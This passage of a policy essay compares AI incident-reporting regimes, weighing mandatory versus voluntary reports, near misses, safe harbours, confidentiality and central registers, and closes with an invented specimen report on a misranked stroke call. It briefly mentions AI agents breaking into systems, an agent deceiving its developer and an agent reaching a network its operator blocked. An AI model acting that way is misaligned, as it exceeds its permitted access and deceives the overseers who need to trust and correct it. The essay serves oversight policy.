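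The risk of federal enforcement may be shrinking. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a federal memo in June 2026 argued against enforcing the law on the basis of unequal outcomes alone. But private lawsuits continue, including *Mobley v. Workday*, which tests whether a vendor of hiring software can be liable for discrimination. A safe harbour could limit penalties for an employer that publishes a bad ratio and promptly fixes the program. It would have to leave rejected applicants some way to claim compensation, or they would bear the loss when an employer disclosed a problem.

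## The design choices on which the regimes differ

A safe harbour for hiring audits is one of many choices lawmakers could make differently. The two tables below compare the choices they have made so far. The agent break-ins of 2026 have no separate row because, to the extent that any reporting law covers them, they come under the rules for the most capable models.

| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
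|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | Manufacturer | Serious event that isn't on the label | 15 days | FDA |
| US medical devices | Manufacturer, importer and facility using the device | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if repeated | 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days if urgent | FDA |
| US automated vehicles | Companies that NHTSA names | Crash with the automation on at some point from 30 seconds before it | 5 days for severe crashes | NHTSA |
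| US aviation (ASRS) | Pilots, controllers and mechanics, voluntarily | Safety concern, including a near miss | None, but 10 days to qualify for the waiver | NASA |
| EU high-risk AI | Provider | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office |
| EU, most capable models | Developer | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office |
| California, most capable models | Developer | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Cal OES |
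| California companion chatbots | Operator | None; the operator reports totals | Yearly | Office of Suicide Prevention |
| New York City hiring software | Employer or employment agency | Use of a covered tool | Audit within the past year | The public |

| Regime | Protection for reporters | Exposure data | Who investigates | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | Health workers who report voluntarily have a liability shield | No | Manufacturer and FDA | Individual reports |
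| US medical devices | Same shield | No | Manufacturer and FDA | Individual reports |
| US automated vehicles | None | No | NHTSA | Individual reports, partly redacted |
| US aviation (ASRS) | Anonymity and a waiver of some penalties | No | NASA analysts; the NTSB for accidents | Anonymous reports |
| EU high-risk AI | No immunity from fines | Not required | Provider | Not required |
| EU, most capable models | A report isn't an admission of wrongdoing | Not required | Developer; the AI Office can demand documents | Not required |
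| California, most capable models | Employees only | Not required | No investigation required | Anonymised yearly summary |
| California companion chatbots | None | Not required | No investigation required | Yearly totals |
| New York City hiring software | None | Numbers of applicants | Independent auditor | Summary of the latest audit |

The entries on health workers come from *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), in which Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compared 11 US reporting systems. They too consider usage figures essential for judging a risk, but New York City's hiring law is the only regime in the tables that requires them.

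### Wei and Heim's seven dimensions

Wei and Heim sort the choices in designing a reporting system into seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from incidents, or holding someone accountable |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, workers, users, victims, other outsiders and governments |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm |
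| Enforcement | Voluntary, or mandatory by law |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous |
| What follows a report | Sharing information, public disclosure, an audit or regulatory action |

Safety incidents involve danger to people from an AI system, security incidents involve attacks on the system, and rights incidents involve harms such as discrimination. One event can be all three, but most of the reporting systems that Wei and Heim studied don't accept both safety and rights incidents.

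The fourth dimension is how far a fault has progressed from its origin toward an injury. Suppose an update makes the call-ranking program misjudge calls made through interpreters. That flaw is a hazard. When an ambulance service with many such callers installs the update, the hazard becomes a situation. If the program then misranks a stroke and a dispatcher corrects the ranking in time, the event is a near miss. If nobody corrects it, the result may be harm. An expert who tests the program could report the hazard before it delays any ambulance.

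On anonymity, a confidential system knows who sent each report but doesn't tell others. In an anonymous system, only the reporter knows.

The seven dimensions describe institutions and leave out what a report contains. A government could make sensible choices on all seven and still be unable to tell whether harm is rising if it doesn't ask for exposure data, such as how widely each system is used.

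### Four proposals

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes three reporting channels. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, other individuals and groups could report voluntarily, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have a separate, simple channel. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents.

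The OECD's common reporting framework deals mainly with the reporting form. Perset and colleagues began with 88 possible items from four existing collections, kept the ten that appeared in at least three of those collections, and added 19 that filled gaps. Countries can use the form for mandatory or voluntary reports and may make more of its items compulsory.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a research organisation, responds to the agent break-ins. Its seven recommendations are to:

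1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to identify whose agent was involved
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports
7. require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

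McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, advises governments to start with security incidents. Governments already know how to collect data on software vulnerabilities, and companies resist less because a security report doesn't have to describe a harm somebody could sue over. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting.

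The OECD form could serve any of the other three proposals, but it collects much less information than GovAI wants developers to preserve. The proposals conflict more sharply over which incidents to cover first. GovAI's priorities and McGregor's overlap on cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which was both a safety failure at OpenAI and a security breach at Hugging Face. But a misranked stroke call, a chatbot that encourages self-harm and a biased hiring program involve no computer attack. If governments start with security incidents, as McGregor proposes, people harmed in these ways have to wait for reporting to cover their cases, perhaps for a long time, since the liability that makes those cases politically difficult won't go away. McGregor's approach is easier to enact, and he asks governments to label the data explicitly as AI security incidents, which he says resolves many conflicts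 between professional communities.

### Mandatory or voluntary reports

A voluntary system receives reports only from those willing to participate. NASA also runs a confidential programme for US railways, modelled on its aviation system, but Wei and Heim note that only 23 of 800 railway companies took part. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

There is also some evidence that mandatory reporting reduces harm. Wei and Heim cite a study of state data breach laws, which found that requiring companies to report breaches to the attorney general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, so companies there didn't report them even when the encryption key was also stolen. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. AI developers may respond differently, and complaints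 are an imperfect measure of crime, but these figures are at least a measure of harm to consumers rather than of the number of reports filed.

The argument for voluntary reporting is that a legal duty usually covers only severe harm, so an engineer who notices something odd may have nothing that meets the definition of a reportable incident. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes this argument on behalf of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It warns that companies will share less if sharing an early warning can trigger a duty to report.

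The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says this has led to concrete safety improvements, but its brief doesn't describe any, and outsiders can't check the claim. A broader duty would apply to the same companies.

Gailmard and co-authors recommend a mandatory tier that starts with a narrow set of severe events, and voluntary reports for the rest. CSET's proposal is similar but adds the separate public channel. Anyone measuring a trend would have to count the tiers separately. Voluntary reports can double because a campaign encouraged people to file them, and adding them to the mandatory reports would hide any trend in the mandatory ones.

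### Actual harm only, or near misses too

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the state laws on the most capable models set too high a threshold for reporting. Whether an agent deceived its developer, or whether its behaviour shows increased catastrophic risk, may become clear only after an investigation, yet the report is supposed to supply the information that starts that investigation. The paper proposes requiring a report when an event is unexpected, reveals advanced capabilities in a dangerous field, or shows that a safety measure failed. In return, the reports could be short, and lawmakers could keep the narrow triggers for more demanding disclosures.

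The large number of near misses is a reason both for and against requiring companies to report them. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. If an authority received 1,000 reports in those proportions, its staff would have to find the fewer than ten that involved major harm. But larger numbers make a change easier to detect. An analyst can conclude almost nothing from a rise from four serious incidents to five, whereas a rise from 200 near misses to 250 is hard to explain by chance if the events are independent and companies haven't begun to report them more diligently.

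The Frontier Model Forum objects that broad definitions bury important reports and that companies interpret vague definitions differently. Companies can also exploit vague rules. When it was unclear which defect records carmakers had to hand over, some denied that a defect existed or that it affected safety, according to Wei and Heim. One later recalled its cars for the problem that NHTSA had identified.

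This is a good argument against vague triggers, but a near-miss trigger can be precise. For example, a rule could cover cases where an agent connected to a network that its operator had blocked, which leaves a record, rather than cases where an agent "created a foreseeable risk", which is a matter of opinion. Lawmakers could make reporting mandatory for a short list of recordable events and leave the rest to voluntary reports. That would give GovAI much of what it wants without requiring companies to report every anomaly.

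### A regulator or a neutral body

A regulator can order a company to withdraw a dangerous system. People may be more willing to report their own mistakes to a neutral body, as pilots do to NASA, because it doesn't have that power. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want to hear about incidents that make its own work look bad.

NASA also runs the railway programme, which shows that being neutral isn't enough if the recipient lacks the trust of those who report. In aviation, the FAA involved airlines and workers early in the design of its system, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes in partnership with unions. AI companies have almost no unions, and a neutral recipient for AI reports would probably have to build trust from nothing with companies that compete closely and guard technical details.

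Who should receive a report depends on who is making it. A provider that knows its program contributed to a death should tell an authority that can act on the information. An engineer who nearly released a faulty update has less to gain from telling a regulator, and a neutral body could pass on the lesson without naming the engineer. That body would need a rule about which reports it must hand over, like NASA's rule for reports of crimes and accidents.

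CSET's proposed investigation agency would be a third institution, modelled on transport safety boards. Like any independent investigator of AI incidents, it would need a legal right to see companies' records.

### Channels for users and victims

Companies often learn about failures from people rather than from automated monitors. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services, and automated monitors detected the rest.

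These were service failures, such as slow responses and failed deployments, so the 38.3% doesn't apply directly to injuries. Some of the gap may also disappear as the technology matures, because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. But the monitors came from older kinds of software, and users were often the ones who noticed a model's bad answers. A monitor can easily detect that a program has stopped responding, while detecting that a fluent answer is wrong is much harder, and detecting that somebody acted on that answer is harder still.

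Incidents in the AI services also took about 72% longer to resolve on average. Chen and colleagues link this partly to human reporting, because staff often had to pass such incidents from one team to another. A channel for the public would have the same problem on a larger scale, since a patient can't be expected to know which company made the software or which agency supervises it.

Most people complain to the organisation they dealt with. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency (some told more than one). The stroke patient's daughter would therefore probably complain to the ambulance service. If she is the only one who suspects a problem, neither the provider nor the authority will hear about it unless the service has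 to pass her complaint on.

A government web form for victims is cheap, and a regulator can use it to find incidents that companies withheld. Requiring deployers to log every complaint about harm and forward it to the provider would probably reach more victims. It would also give inspectors the dated record they need to check whether the provider reported on time. Neither channel helps people who don't know that AI was involved, such as most rejected job applicants.

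### Confidentiality or publication

An authority can keep confidential who filed the report, which company it concerns, and what happened. The case for confidentiality is clearest for the reporter's identity. Wei and Heim found that workers who fear reprisals often don't report, and that the fear persists even in anonymous systems. Investigators also can't ask an anonymous reporter questions, so a confidential system is usually more useful than an anonymous one if people trust it.

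Secrecy about the company is harder to justify. Wei and Heim point out that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public. Publication also lets outsiders find what an agency missed. Gailmard and co-authors describe RADAR, a project in which academic researchers investigated drug reactions and found harm from cancer and blood-thinning drugs that neither clinical trials nor routine surveillance had detected. Their work led to changes in drug labels. Arnold and Llerena observe that after the Hugging Face break-in, researchers, critics and even employees of rival companies soon asked useful questions in public.

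Details of a security flaw can help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold them until the developer has fixed it. In the software industry, whoever finds a flaw already tells the developer first, and the details come out later. An AI authority could adopt the same practice, with a time limit so that a slow fix doesn't keep the flaw secret forever.

Analyzing trends doesn't require full publication. An authority could give each system a code that stays the same from year to year, then publish the number of incidents and the amount of use for each code. Readers could still identify the developers of the most capable models because there are so few of them, so lawmakers should decide whether confidentiality for those companies is worth the loss of information.

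### Safe harbour or full liability

A company's written account of a harm can become evidence against it. Wei and Heim note that some firms therefore keep fewer records. Even a mandatory report then has few records to support it. McGregor suggests that companies have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This might well make products safer, but outsiders would have less to check.

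GovAI and Gailmard et al. favour safe harbours. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* would protect companies from punishment if they report promptly and openly, unless they were wilfully negligent. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, adds an incentive for voluntary schemes. Developers would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith.

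Fines alone may not persuade developers to report candidly. Suppose that a candid report would add $5 million to a developer's expected legal costs, and that a developer that stays silent has a one in ten chance of being caught (both figures are invented). Under California's law for the most capable models, the maximum fine is $1 million, so the expected fine is at most $100,000. A company that cared only about money would stay silent. It would do so even if it were certain to be caught, because the maximum fine is less than the $5 million in expected legal costs.

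In the EU, the maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million. A one in ten chance of that fine is an expected loss of $60 million, so the same company would report. Authorities rarely start with the maximum, but a small fraction of it would be enough to make this company report. The need for a safe harbour therefore depends on how large the penalties are and how often inspectors discover unreported incidents. A state that can't increase either has more reason to offer one.

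The objection to protection is that it may hurt the people who were harmed. If a report cancelled a provider's liability, the stroke patient would lose compensation because the provider had done its legal duty. The provider would also have less reason to test its next update. The evidence that protection increases reporting is weak. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts couldn't obtain the reports, but that measures what physicians say they would do, and AI companies may behave differently.

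Lawmakers can avoid much of this conflict by treating the report differently from the facts in it. They could bar a regulator from fining a company for what it promptly disclosed, and bar the use of the report in court. The logs, emails and test results would remain available to anyone who sues. The patient could still prove the case, and the company would have less to fear from writing a frank account. It would still face some risk, because people who read the report could learn where to look for evidence.

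### One register or several

The main argument for a central register is that the same model can both rank emergency calls and score loan applications. Without a central register, reports of one fault could be scattered among several sector regulators, as they could be among several national authorities in the EU. The argument for separate registers is that sector regulators have relevant expertise. FDA reviewers know which heart rhythms are dangerous, for example, and NHTSA staff know how cars crash.

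Gailmard and co-authors propose reporting AI incidents through existing systems where possible and flagging those that concern another agency. CSET proposes a central set of minimum requirements that each agency could adapt. In the UK, Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, suggested that the government's technology department create a pilot database. The database would start with the most urgent gap and could eventually collect reports from every regulator.

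Sector regulators can keep their own forms and still report to a central office if all the forms include the same core items and each event has one ID that agencies share. The office could then combine these items without copying medical records or trade secrets. The OECD's form could supply many of the core items.

The regulators would also need common rules for counting, such as whether a fault that affects forty patients is one incident or forty.

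### Duplicate reports and overload

In US cybersecurity, each agency writes its own incident reporting rules. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal reporting requirements across 22 agencies, some of them duplicates. As a result, a company may have to report the same attack several times, with different deadlines, while its staff are still trying to stop it.

A single point of entry would help by letting an AI company report an incident once. The receiving office would forward the report to California, New York or a sector regulator, each of which would still apply its own law. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center works this way for oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies, forwarding each report to the agencies responsible.

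Phased reports also reduce the burden. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could begin with a simple notice and add the details once it has dealt with the emergency. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will guess at the root cause if they have to report it within days.

Even short reports can overwhelm an authority. Ten reviewers who each read eight reports a day, 220 days a year, would read 17,600 a year. If the authority receives 100,000 near-miss reports in a year, it could use software to sort them, but it would need to know what the software overlooks.

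One solution is to read every severe report and a random sample of the others. If reviewers read 5,000 of 100,000 minor reports and find a genuine fault in 100, the full set probably contains about 2,000, with a 95% range of roughly 1,600 to 2,400. Repeating this each year would show whether faults were becoming more common among the reports, at a cost the authority could control. The sample would miss most individual faults, so it can't replace a search for dangerous ones, but reviewers can use it to test the sorting software by checking whether the software flagged the faults they found.

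### A specimen report

The report below is about the misranked stroke call, and its details are invented. It uses several features of the template by Sidhu and colleagues, including numbered follow-ups and a column that separates facts from estimates. The provider files it three months after the event, as an update to a much shorter notice.

| Field | Entry | Certainty | Needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
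| Incident ID and report type | 2028-0417, follow-up | Known | Both |
| Provider and deployer | The software company and the ambulance service | Known | Both |
| Date of event | 14 March 2028 | Known | Both |
| Date of detection | 2 April, when the service reviewed a complaint from the patient's daughter | Known | Both |
| Date the provider became aware | 3 April | Known | Both |
| Date of first notice to the authority | 5 April | Known | Both |
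| What happened | The program gave a stroke call a low rank. The caller spoke through an interpreter, and the dispatcher followed the ranking. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late | Known | Both |
| Harm | One patient lost the use of an arm | Known | Both |
| Contribution of the delay | Earlier treatment might have prevented the disability | Estimated | The case |
| Suspected cause | An update that misjudges interpreted calls | Estimated | The case |
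| Records kept | Call audio, inputs, rankings, override log and a copy of the faulty version | Known | The case |
| Action taken | The provider withdrew the update on 20 April, and the authority warned other services | Known | The case |
| **System version** | 4.2, released on 5 March | Known | **Trend** |
| **Exposure in the period** | Version 4.2 ranked 2,400 interpreted calls at all services. Version 4.1 ranked 9,600 in the previous six months | Known | **Trend** |
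| **Link to earlier reports** | Four similar incidents with version 4.2 and one with version 4.1, listed by ID | Known | **Trend** |
| **Later outcome** | After 90 days, the patient is alive but hasn't regained the use of the arm | Known | **Trend** |

An investigator could settle most of this case without the last four fields. The version also matters, but the investigator could find it in the logs. An analyst with a thousand reports can't check the logs for each one, so the version has to be in the report.

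The exposure figures and the links make it possible to compare the two versions. Version 4.2 has five incidents in 2,400 interpreted calls, or about 2.1 per 1,000. Version 4.1 has one in 9,600, or about 0.1 per 1,000, so the reported rate is 20 times as high with the new version. If the two versions were equally safe and services reported incidents equally often, the chance of at least five of the six incidents falling under version 4.2 would be about 0.16%.

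Some of the twentyfold difference could come from uneven reporting, because services' staff probably searched recent calls more carefully than old ones once the authority warned them. An analyst can use the dates of detection to repeat the comparison with only the incidents that services found before the warning. The provider can also avoid the problem by running the same old calls through both versions.

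The OECD's form has no field for the number of uses or for links to other incidents. The provider can usually supply both, so an authority could let anyone submit the basic facts and require the provider to add the rest.

The authority needs to check the later outcome at a fixed time after each incident. If it updates some reports after a month and others after two years, the older incidents will look worse simply because more of the patients have had time to die. Checking every patient at 90 days and again after a year lets an analyst compare the harm from one version of a system with the harm from the next.
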